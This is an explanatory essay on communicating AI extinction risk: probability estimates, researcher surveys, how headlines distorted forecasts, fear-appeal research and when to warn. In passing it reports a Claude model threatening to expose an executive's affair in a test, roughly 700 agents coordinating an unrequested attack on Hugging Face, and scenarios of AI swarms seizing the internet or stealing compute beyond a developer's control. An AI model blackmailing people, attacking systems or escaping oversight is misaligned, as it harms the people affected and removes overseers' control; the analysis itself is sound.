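The basis of an estimate is harder to describe, because a speaker can be unsure about both the event and the reasoning behind the estimate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can claim 95% confidence. The paper applies this idea to safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to show that a system is safe enough to release. In the small piece of a safety case it examines, seven components must all hold. To be 95%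 confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubted that developers could reach that level, especially where the argument depends on predictions. Anyone who says without qualification that a model is safe therefore needs a great deal of support for the claim.

Barrett and colleagues also describe a more modest claim, that the chance of cyber misuse causing more than a stated financial loss or number of deaths is below a stated percentage. Warnings can use the same form, which commits speakers to a severity as well as a likelihood, unlike "a serious risk of major harm".

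### Evan Hubinger's figure

The best-known estimate of 2026 is Hubinger's, which VandeHei and Allen quote from his reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." That is his estimate of the chance of human extinction by about September 2036. He presented the belief that extinction could happen as one his colleagues share, but the number as his own.

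He said little about what his estimate assumed or what it was based on. GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried that AI might soon improve itself, but did not explain how it would wipe people out. The post included no calculation and didn't specify whether the figure assumed that companies would carry on as they were or that governments would step in. "More than 10%" is a lower limit, so it would fit a private estimate of 11% or 60%.

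Journalists and commentators soon changed the parts he had supplied. VandeHei and Allen opened their report by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That matches Coxon's "by the end of the decade" but is several years shorter than Hubinger's period. The page summary of Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) attributes to "people in the artificial intelligence industry" the view that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. It gives no number, so readers can't tell whether "could" means a one-in-a-million chance or an even one.

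The headline of Briefly's *Shut It Down* attributed the figure of more than 10% to a former Anthropic employee, apparently confusing Hubinger with Coxon, and left out that it applied to the next decade. The writer Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* quoted Hubinger's post accurately, but its title presented employees' personal opinions as a threat by the company. Accuracy would have taken only a few more words. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) included the event, the period and the source of the estimate in one clause, reporting that in Hubinger's view the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10%.

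The owner matters because "a researcher estimates", "Anthropic says" and "experts say" are different claims:

- "A researcher estimates" means that one informed person holds the view. Anyone can check it by reading the post.
- "Anthropic says" means that the company has adopted the figure, so that regulators and investors could hold it to the number. tbreak, a technology site, found no Anthropic forecast giving the same probability.
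- "Experts say" is a claim about a group, and needs evidence about what the group thinks.

Quoting a few famous people isn't enough to support the third claim. The estimates Axios collected range from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of doom to the view of Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A writer could pick experts from that list to support almost any number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.9%, which would make survival ten times as likely.

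### Converting between periods

People often want to compare a ten-year risk with an annual one, such as the risk of dying in a car crash. Suppose that the chance of extinction is exactly 10% over ten years and the same in every year. If the annual chance is p, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving all ten is (1 − p)^10. This has to equal 0.9, so:

p = 1 − 0.9^0.1 ≈ 0.0105, or about 1.05% a year.

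Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low because people face the danger in the tenth year only if they have survived the first nine.

The constant rate is an assumption, and Hubinger's own remarks are evidence against it. If existing models pose little risk and the danger comes from later ones, the annual chance starts near zero and rises. For example, if there were no risk for five years and an equal risk in each of the next five, the chance in each of those later years would be about 2.1%. The total over the decade would still be 10%, but somebody who heard only "about 1% a year" wouldn't know that governments had five years to act before the danger began.

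Converting an estimate to a longer period can distort it even more. At a constant rate, 10% in a decade becomes 65% in a century, a figure Hubinger never gave. Converting to a shorter period can also mislead. The 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. At a constant rate, that is about 0.5% a decade, a twentieth of Hubinger's minimum. But a researcher who answered 5% might have expected nearly all of the danger to fall within the next 20 years, which would make the gap much smaller. It is usually better to keep the period the speaker used.

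### What surveys of AI researchers show

Claims about AI experts' views on extinction usually come from surveys of researchers that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It published the latest results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and Alexander describes them as mostly academics with no company affiliation. He reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In the same survey, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

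According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey method changed little from year to year. In 2023 the project wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in any of six venues. It offered payment and described the subject as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. It received 2,778 responses, which it counts as a 15% response rate. For 2024, the *FAQ* mentions tens of thousands of people who did not take part, so the response rate was probably below 10%. AI Impacts' website calls the 2024 survey the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because its previous survey was much larger.

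A low response rate matters most if worried researchers are more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked this in 2023 by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate was also 5%, which is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result. The check can't rule out every bias. For example, women replied about two-thirds as often as the average and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, although they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

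A median of 5% means that half the respondents said 5% or more and half said 5% or less. It doesn't mean that they agreed on 5%, or that 5% is correct. On one version of the 2023 question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Five people answering 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55% would produce the same median and mean, although only one of them believes the chance is 5%. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, therefore suggests an agreement that didn't exist. It also omits "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which the question included. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which reported critics' objections to the survey, correctly said that half of respondents had predicted a probability of 5% or more.

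AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability its respondents gave was for literal extinction. Some of them mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. A journalist who shortens the question to "extinction" may therefore report a more severe event than many respondents had in mind.

Small changes in wording also changed the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. One asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another added "within the next 100 years", and the median was still 5%. The third asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. That event is narrower, because AI could also destroy humanity by helping someone start a war or a plague, and a narrower event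 can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. No individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but the group's answers were inconsistent.

Forecasts of AI progress were just as sensitive to phrasing. According to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, the date at which researchers expected human-level performance moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 on one phrasing and 48 years earlier on another. The biggest effect AI Impacts mentions comes from a separate study by Ezra Karger and colleagues. When they gave people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for the chance of extinction as "1 in X", the answers were nearly a million times lower than answers in percentages. A change of that size would turn 5% into roughly one in 20 million. AI Impacts replies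 that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who meant a tiny chance would more naturally have typed 0 or 1% than 5%.

These problems make it risky to read a trend into the 2024 result. If more than half of the respondents gave at least 10%, the median must be at least 10%, twice the usual figure for 2023. Researchers may well have become more worried, but the result could also depend on the version of the question. The cut-off also affects the result. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a chance *greater than* 10%, depending on the version. Many people answer in round numbers, so including those who said exactly 10% could raise the share considerably without anyone changing their mind.

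O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for extinction probabilities, because asking for them treats researchers as able to predict the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Their survey has its own weaknesses, including a low response rate. The 7.6% they report counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed came from 99,516 invitations, a rate of about 4%.

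Their result is compatible with AI Impacts', because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of disaster later this century and still worry most about criminals who are using AI now. It would be wrong to write "Only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction", since people who name one top worry may have others. "Most AI researchers fear extinction" would overstate the findings, because giving a 10% chance is not the same as being afraid.

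Averages across all experts also hide differences between groups. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models but also have more reason to believe in their employers' products. A communicator should therefore say which experts gave an estimate and when, particularly if the survey predates the break-ins of 2026.

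### Probability words and honest uncertainty

Speakers who dislike numbers often use words such as "unlikely", which people understand very differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for anything below 33% and "very unlikely" for anything below 10%. In Kestin and Soares' survey, "unlikely" meant 5 to 20%. Both definitions cover a 15% chance of extinction, but many people who heard that extinction was "unlikely" would stop worrying.

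In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues tested the climate panel's terms for likelihood on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. People consistently took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, overestimating "very unlikely" and underestimating "very likely". Putting the numerical range next to each term brought their interpretations closer to the panel's and helped them tell the terms apart. Someone who calls an AI disaster "very unlikely" may therefore alarm people more than they meant to, and can make this less likely by adding "by which I mean less than 10%".

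Speakers who give a numerical range around an estimate seem to lose little trust, although many communicators worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read only a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, while others also saw a numerical range around it or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

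That finding may not fully apply to the risk of extinction. Statisticians can calculate a range for unemployment from a sample, but a range for extinction risk would mostly express somebody's judgement, so readers might reasonably trust it less.

Lower trust can also be the right result, but telling people accurately how large a risk is doesn't by itself help them decide what to do. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, ran an experiment with 500 people on using chatbots for health information. Some saw only a generic disclaimer, and others read a structured account of the risks. The structured account moderately reduced trust in the chatbots, and more so when it dealt specifically with health. It did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot, though those who already understood AI better gained confidence and those who disliked analytical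 thinking lost some.

The journalist Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues turned this kind of research into advice in *Five rules for evidence communication* (2020). Their rules are to inform rather than persuade, to offer balance but not false balance, to disclose uncertainties, to state the quality of the evidence, and to warn people in advance about misinformation. False balance means giving a well-supported claim and a baseless one equal weight. Blastland and his colleagues also advise using numbers, with or without words, but not words alone.

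Following these rules, a report of Hubinger's estimate might read: "Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He considers today's models low-risk but worries about future ones that improve themselves. The figure is his own judgement, and other researchers give much lower and much higher ones." The report could add that Anthropic has not adopted the number, since readers are most likely to assume that it has.

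Campaigners may find the rule against persuasion too strict, since their job is to persuade. They can still follow the other rules and say openly that they are arguing for a policy. A campaigner who quotes the highest available estimate without saying it is the highest is no longer informing people.

### The dispute over extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that such care does not address a deeper problem. They considered three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can use records of similar events, but nothing similar enough to human extinction by AI has ever happened. Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for advanced AI. That leaves subjective judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction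 forecasts amount to guesses presented as numbers.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimate of a rare danger. Forecasters prove their skill on questions that are soon settled, such as elections, and the usual scoring methods barely penalize exaggerating a rare danger. Under one common method, which squares the error, a forecaster who gives a 1% chance to something that doesn't happen gets a penalty of 0.0001, while one who gives 0.01% gets almost none. Telling the two apart by their scores would take a huge number of similar questions. In a 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues, AI specialists gave a median of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and forecasters with strong records gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

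Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a stranger's hunch isn't such a reason, even when it is stated as a percentage. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

AI Impacts answers that policy always depends on guesses about the future. A government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it has to weigh the dangers, and if nobody gives a number, officials will act on a vaguer estimate that nobody can inspect. British ministers were making an estimate when they called the risk from BSE remote, and President Trump's claim that the disasters "won't happen" is effectively an estimate of zero. AI Impacts adds that researchers' guesses were useful because they disproved a common belief that nobody working in AI was worried.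 But it agrees that its figures are rough, and thinks people should respond with more careful analysis before acting on the exact numbers.

Both sides are right about different uses of a probability estimate. If hundreds of researchers put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, that is a good reason to investigate, even if none of them can defend the exact figure. But such estimates are a poor basis for weighing costs and benefits. Multiplying 8 billion people by 3% gives 240 million expected deaths, and using 0.38% instead gives about 30 million. Either total would seem to justify almost any precaution. Supporters of strict precautions might conclude that the exact probability doesn't matter, while Narayanan and Kapoor would ask why the government should accept even the lower one.

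Speakers can cite an extinction estimate to show how worried a person or group is, but shouldn't use it as the main argument for a particular law. Evidence that people can check, such as the logs of a model breaking into another company's computers, is better for that. Speakers who have no estimate they believe can say so, and then say whether they think the danger is large enough to act on.

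## Matching the tone to the evidence

A message can give an accurate probability and still leave readers much more frightened, or much calmer, than the evidence warrants. Suppose a campaigner correctly writes that a disaster has a 5% chance, then spends nine of the article's ten paragraphs describing it. Most readers will remember the disaster better than the number. A company can do the reverse by putting the 5% in an appendix to a cheerful announcement. Proportion therefore depends on verbs, examples and emphasis as well as figures.

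### Signs of catastrophising

An editor can look for four signs of catastrophising in a text:

- The worst case appears as the expected case. A speaker who thinks AI will probably disrupt office work, and might at worst abolish it, writes only about abolition. The editor can ask what the speaker thinks is most likely and see whether the text mentions it.
- The conditions have gone. "If companies keep removing safeguards, agents could do serious damage" becomes "Agents could do serious damage."
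- Disaster appears inevitable. The text offers no way for things to turn out well, although the speaker believes there is one.
- A rare case stands for common ones. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, a Claude model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The researchers had built the scenario to provoke bad behaviour, so "AI blackmails people" is misleading without that fact.

These signs are reasons to check a text, but they don't prove that it exaggerates. A doctor who tells a patient that an untreated infection will be fatal is presenting the worst case as the expected one, and may be right. Wording exaggerates when it goes beyond the speaker's evidence.

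False reassurance has similar signs. The speaker presents the best case as the expected one, shortens "safe as long as the safeguards hold" to "safe", or treats one trouble-free trial as proof that every future use will be trouble-free.

### The swarm forecast and its headlines

Amodei's forecast about swarms of AI agents is a good test because the original is short and several outlets reported it within days. The forecast grew out of the break-in at Hugging Face. In *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, Franzen (2026) reports METR's finding that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have been working separately, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

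In his September essay, Amodei worried that "in 6–12 months such a swarm could be capable of" seizing the whole internet through a botnet. He qualified the forecast in several ways:

- The swarm would be more capable than the one in July, and about as badly aligned.
- The dates assumed that AI would go on improving at an accelerating rate.
- He was describing what the swarm might be able to do, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it would do it.
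- He called this a worry and gave no probability.
- The damage could "potentially" reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

Kumar's headline, *AI Will Take Over The Internet In 12 Months* (2026), dropped nearly all of these qualifications. It changed "could be capable of" to "will" and presented the far end of the range as a deadline. The summary line of Berkowitz's *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (2026) kept "could" but gave only the near end of the range, "as soon as six months from now". Franzen's opening sentence kept the condition that the swarm would be more capable, but put the danger "within half a year", which is when Amodei's range begins. Franzen later quoted the forecast in full.

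Other journalists kept more of the original or understated it. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* included "could be capable of" in its headline. The Associated Press's *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reported possible damage of "billions of dollars", which could be a hundredth of the figure Amodei gave.

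An accurate headline could have been "Anthropic chief fears AI swarms may become able to seize the internet within a year". It is longer than Kumar's, but it keeps the worry, the "may" and the difference between being able to seize the internet and doing it.

The original had faults before any journalist reported it. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected objections from security specialists. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute said that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, whereas a swarm needs AI models and a lot of computing power. A company that supplies the model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use a freely available model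 still have to pay for the computing.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, made a similar point to Ortutay. The most capable models need huge data centres, so a runaway model would have few places to copy itself to.

Others thought the worry was reasonable, even if it was badly worded. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, described to Ortutay how an AI system might rent or steal computing power outside its developer's control, where nobody could switch it off.

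The specialists disagreed less than one would think from the headlines. Most could accept that swarms may soon do very expensive damage, but several rejected the prediction of a takeover of the entire internet. Amodei would have lost little if he had forecast the damage and left out the word "entire".

The forecast will also be hard to check. It covers March to September 2027, but a lack of incidents in that period wouldn't refute it, because a swarm could have the ability without using it. Amodei could have fixed this by naming a test, such as a swarm taking over a stated number of computers in a sealed copy of a large network.

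### The argument over "doomerism"

Eight months before he made this forecast, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he asked people discussing the risks of AI to avoid "doomerism", acknowledge uncertainty, and intervene as surgically as possible.

He uses "doomerism" in two senses. One is the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", presumably because people who expect to fail stop trying. The other is a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. In his view, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that reminded people of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and by 2025 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than in its dangers.

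He wrote that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". AI might progress more slowly than he expected, and the dangers might never appear. His rule about surgical intervention applies mainly to policy. Regulation can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risk and may be right, so he wanted simple, limited rules until there was stronger evidence.

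Amodei disputes the argument that AI models will inevitably seek power and push humans aside. According to that argument, developers train a model on many different tasks, and power helps with almost all of them, so the model might learn to seek power in general and then do so in the real world. Amodei objects that this treats a plausible story about incentives as a proof. He says it also assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

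He still thinks the danger is real. Models behave in strange and unpredictable ways, some of them persistent and some potentially destructive. For example, a model might decide it was in a video game where the goal was to defeat all the other players. He concludes that disaster is neither inevitable nor even probable "from first principles", but that the risk is serious enough to need a lot of work.

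In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a blog reply to Amodei, Zvi Mowshowitz called "doomerism" a slur that lets Amodei dismiss people more worried than he is without answering them. He found the complaint about science fiction especially weak, since any accurate description of very powerful AI will sound like science fiction. He also disputed Amodei's account of the backlash, blaming it mostly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and partly on people taking their survival so far as evidence that the warnings were overblown. He conceded that some campaigners had overreached, and called the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development a mistake.

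Mowshowitz also rejected Amodei's summary of the pessimists' argument. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, explaining that the argument doesn't depend on how many goals an AI has. The usual thought experiment gives the AI one goal, making paperclips, because a single goal is easier to explain. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred other things, would find power just as useful.

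That reply answers one of Amodei's objections well, but it doesn't establish that disaster is inevitable. Power could be useful to an AI that had also learned to respect limits on how it gets power. Mowshowitz expects things to go badly by default, and says that if they don't, it will be because people acted wisely. "Disaster will happen unless we prevent it" is a much stronger claim than Amodei's, but it still gives readers a reason to act. An editor applying the third sign should check whether a prediction of disaster includes a condition like that.

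The label "doomerism" does more harm than good. It covers both a claim about the world, which people can debate, and a style, which they can only like or dislike. Someone who writes soberly that extinction is likely gets the same label as someone who posts apocalyptic videos. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel treated Amodei's forecast similarly in September, when he told Sabin that anyone can invent "science-fiction plots" if they don't have to show their reasoning. It was fair to demand the reasoning, but he didn't need the remark about science fiction to do so.

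### When to warn

A speaker has to decide whether to warn at all before choosing the words. A simple rule is to warn if

p × L × s > C,

where p is the likelihood of the harm, L is the loss if it happens, s is the share of that loss the warning would prevent, and C is the cost of the warning. The cost includes needless worry, precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and damage to the speaker's credibility. Weather forecasters use a similar comparison, called the cost–loss model, to decide when precautions are worthwhile.

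If there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, and a warning would prevent 20% of the loss at a cost of 1 unit, the warning's expected benefit is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 2 units. That is twice the cost, so the speaker should warn. The warning would be worthwhile at any likelihood above 0.5%.

Most justified warnings of this kind will turn out to be false alarms. If a speaker gave 100 of them about separate dangers, on average 99 would come to nothing and one would save 200 units, while all 100 together would cost 100. But an audience that sees the 99 false alarms may start to ignore the speaker. If the share of the loss that a warning prevents fell from 20% to 8%, the expected benefit of each warning would be only 0.8 units, less than its cost of 1, and it would no longer be worth giving. After a false alarm, a speaker who said "there is a 1% chance" can point to that figure, while one who said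 "this will happen" has lost some of the trust needed for the next warning.

Under the rule, it isn't enough to call the swarm forecast unlikely. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of $200 billion in damage were 1% and that Amodei's essay would prevent a hundredth of the loss. The expected saving would be $20 million, so a sceptic who accepted these figures would need to show that the warning did more than $20 million of harm.

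The rule can fail for warnings about extinction, because some people regard the loss of every future generation as infinite. If L is infinite, then p × L × s is infinite however small the likelihood and however little the warning helps, and no finite cost can outweigh it. The rule would then justify any alarm, including dishonest and contradictory ones. One speaker could warn that developing AI risks extinction, and another that slowing it down would deprive humanity of a technology it needs to survive some later disaster, and both warnings would have an infinite expected benefit.

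Capping the loss doesn't restrain the rule much, and other restraints work better. If the loss is 8 billion lives, the likelihood is one in a million and the share prevented is 1%, the expected benefit is still 80 lives.

Speakers should have some evidence for their estimate of a disaster's likelihood before they use it in a calculation. An incident, a test result or a mechanism that specialists can examine would be enough, but being unable to rule the disaster out would not. Speakers should also ask whether the warning could make the disaster more likely. For example, officials drew al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons by expressing worry about them, and their carelessness was worse because the danger was so large.

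The rule helps a speaker decide whether to give a warning, but the warning must claim only what the evidence supports, however much is at stake. Otherwise, anyone who cared enough about the future could justify saying "will" when the evidence supports only "could".

### What frightening messages do

Much of the argument about tone rests on guesses about how people react to fear. The largest body of experiments on this concerns health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behavior.

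The average effect was d = 0.29, meaning the two groups' averages differed by 0.29 of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the more frightening message would be closer to its recommendation about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was modest and varied a good deal between experiments. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired overall.

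Telling people that they could carry out the recommended action, or that it would work, mattered more than adding fear. Messages that did so had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that didn't. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison of high and moderate fear, the difference was −0.05, which is practically nothing. The margin of error ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so either level could have a modest advantage, but the data don't support making a warning as terrifying as possible.

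The analysis has limits that matter for AI. About four-fifths of the samples concerned health, where readers can usually protect themselves directly. Messages recommending a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, worked better (0.43) than those recommending repeated effort (0.21). Researchers didn't assign these features at random across the experiments, so messages with efficacy statements may have differed in other ways.

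Many experiments measure what people say they'll do rather than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

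Psychologists still disagree about using fear to persuade people. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which Gerjo Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals make people defensive and work only in rare cases, while others cite results like those of Tannenbaum and colleagues as evidence that the appeals work.

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI, because one person's effort hardly changes the danger they face. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions in 63 countries. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the project's data, reports 59,508 eligible participants between July 2022 and July 2023. One group read gloomy facts about the effects of climate change. Participants could then say whether they would share information about the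 climate, and could do a tedious number-checking task that paid for real trees.

The gloomy text increased people's willingness to share by about 12%, more than any other intervention. None of the 11 interventions got people to do more of the tree-planting task, and several got them to do less. A campaigner who judges messages by how often people repost them would therefore choose gloomy ones, which might be a mistake if the aim is to get people to work on the problem.

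### Experiments with messages about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common criticism that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In three experiments, about 10,800 people read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every case, people were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

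This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide up. It doesn't show that extinction warnings never distract anyone, because an experiment on individual readers can't measure how editors use a newspaper's limited pages or how politicians use a parliamentary committee's limited hearings.

A smaller experiment used a longer set of alarming texts. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", affects how people see it. For comparison, the researchers gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages, containing excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of the blackmail experiment. They analysed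 answers from 97 people who had understood the texts well enough.

After reading the packet, readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing 0.32 points lower on the same kind of scale. The change in their fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive. The group that read the packet was small, and the researchers measured its views only immediately before and after the reading, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

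In the four groups that read neutral descriptions of AI (718 people), confidence in safety testing rose by an average of about 0.19. If the groups were otherwise alike, the Doomsday packet lowered confidence by about half a point compared with neutral reading. The comparison also casts doubt on the inconclusive result. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about losing control before and after the reading, and agreement fell in every group, by between 0.29 and 0.75 among the neutral readers but by only 0.14 among the Doomsday readers. The second set of questions may have been harder to agree with, in which case the packet could have increased people's fear without the before-and-after measure showing it.

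Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference on most questions. The experiment tested only one kind of wording and a single reading, but it suggests that editors should worry more about which dangers a text describes than about whether it describes a model as "thinking" or "processing".

### Separating what persuades from what is permissible

Experiments can show that a message changes people's minds, but not that it should. In the Doomsday experiment, participants became less confident in safety testing. The packet corrected a mistake if safety tests are weak and created one if they are strong, but participants had no way to check how good the tests are.

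The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to pay more attention to AI risk, tested messages with 1,063 people in 2025. It recommends using vivid cases regardless of how common they are. This is sensible advice for holding attention, since people remember a named victim better than a rate. But it leads directly to the fourth sign of catastrophising, because readers who hear about one terrible case and nothing else tend to assume there are many.

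A speaker can use a vivid case honestly by being clear about what it is meant to show. One case is enough to prove that something can happen. The break-in at Hugging Face proved that a group of AI agents could coordinate an attack nobody had asked for. To show that something happens often, a speaker needs a count and a total. The UK's AI Security Institute gave both in its figure of nine in 43 test runs for Mythos 5. If nobody knows how common the harm is, the speaker can say so right after the story.

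When campaigners test whether a message persuades people, they could also test whether it leaves them with accurate beliefs. For example, they could show people a story about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, then ask them to estimate how many users in a million this happens to. If the estimates were far higher than the evidence could support, the story would have misled people, however much it increased their support for regulation.

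The same distinction applies to fear. In the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, messages had an average effect of 0.39 when they stressed both how severe a harm was and how likely it was to affect the reader, compared with 0.23 when they stressed only its severity. The margins of error overlap. A campaigner might still conclude that messages work better if they make the danger feel personal and likely, but this is permissible only to the extent that the danger really is both.

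### Warnings that are too weak

All this advice could make speakers too cautious. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued that climate scientists, though often accused of alarmism, tend to understate dangers. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed studies comparing past projections with what had happened since, and found that scientists had under-predicted several important effects of global warming, especially in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

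They attribute this to the values of science. Scientists admire restraint, scepticism and a dispassionate manner, so a dramatic result can look unscientific even when the evidence for it is good. A researcher may therefore demand more evidence for a frightening conclusion than for a mild one. This would explain why the panel left faster ice flow out of its 2007 range for sea-level rise, since leaving out what nobody could estimate would have seemed more rigorous than guessing.

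Brysse and her colleagues chose particular cases, and acknowledged that scientists had sometimes over-predicted as well. Their finding also may not apply to AI, because climate scientists work in a discipline that punishes exaggeration, whereas an AI researcher can gain followers, funding or prestige by predicting enormous benefits or harms. Still, the committees that watered down their assessments of BSE show that understatement happens outside climate science too. An institution that checks its drafts only for exaggeration will end up understating risks, because it leaves the understatements uncorrected.

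Bloomberg's Parmy Olson made a different complaint about Amodei's September essay. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) argued that if he really agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning, as he said he did, he would stop Anthropic's most advanced research, above all on AI that builds its own successors, instead of proposing to slow down. She pointed out that biologists voluntarily halted some gene-splicing experiments in 1974.

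Olson criticized Amodei for asking for too little, given what he claimed to believe. She didn't think his language was too mild, and mentioned "his tendency to exaggerate" in the same column. A warning can therefore overstate the danger and still ask for too little. When speakers describe a catastrophe but propose a modest adjustment, readers can infer that they either believe the danger is smaller than they have suggested or have some reason for not acting on it, and a journalist can ask which.

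Amodei's January essay uses the heading "autonomy risks" for the possibility that AI takes over and kills everyone. Mowshowitz considers this lack of bluntness a major weakness because it lets people who would rather not listen easily ignore the warning. "At some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying," he wrote.

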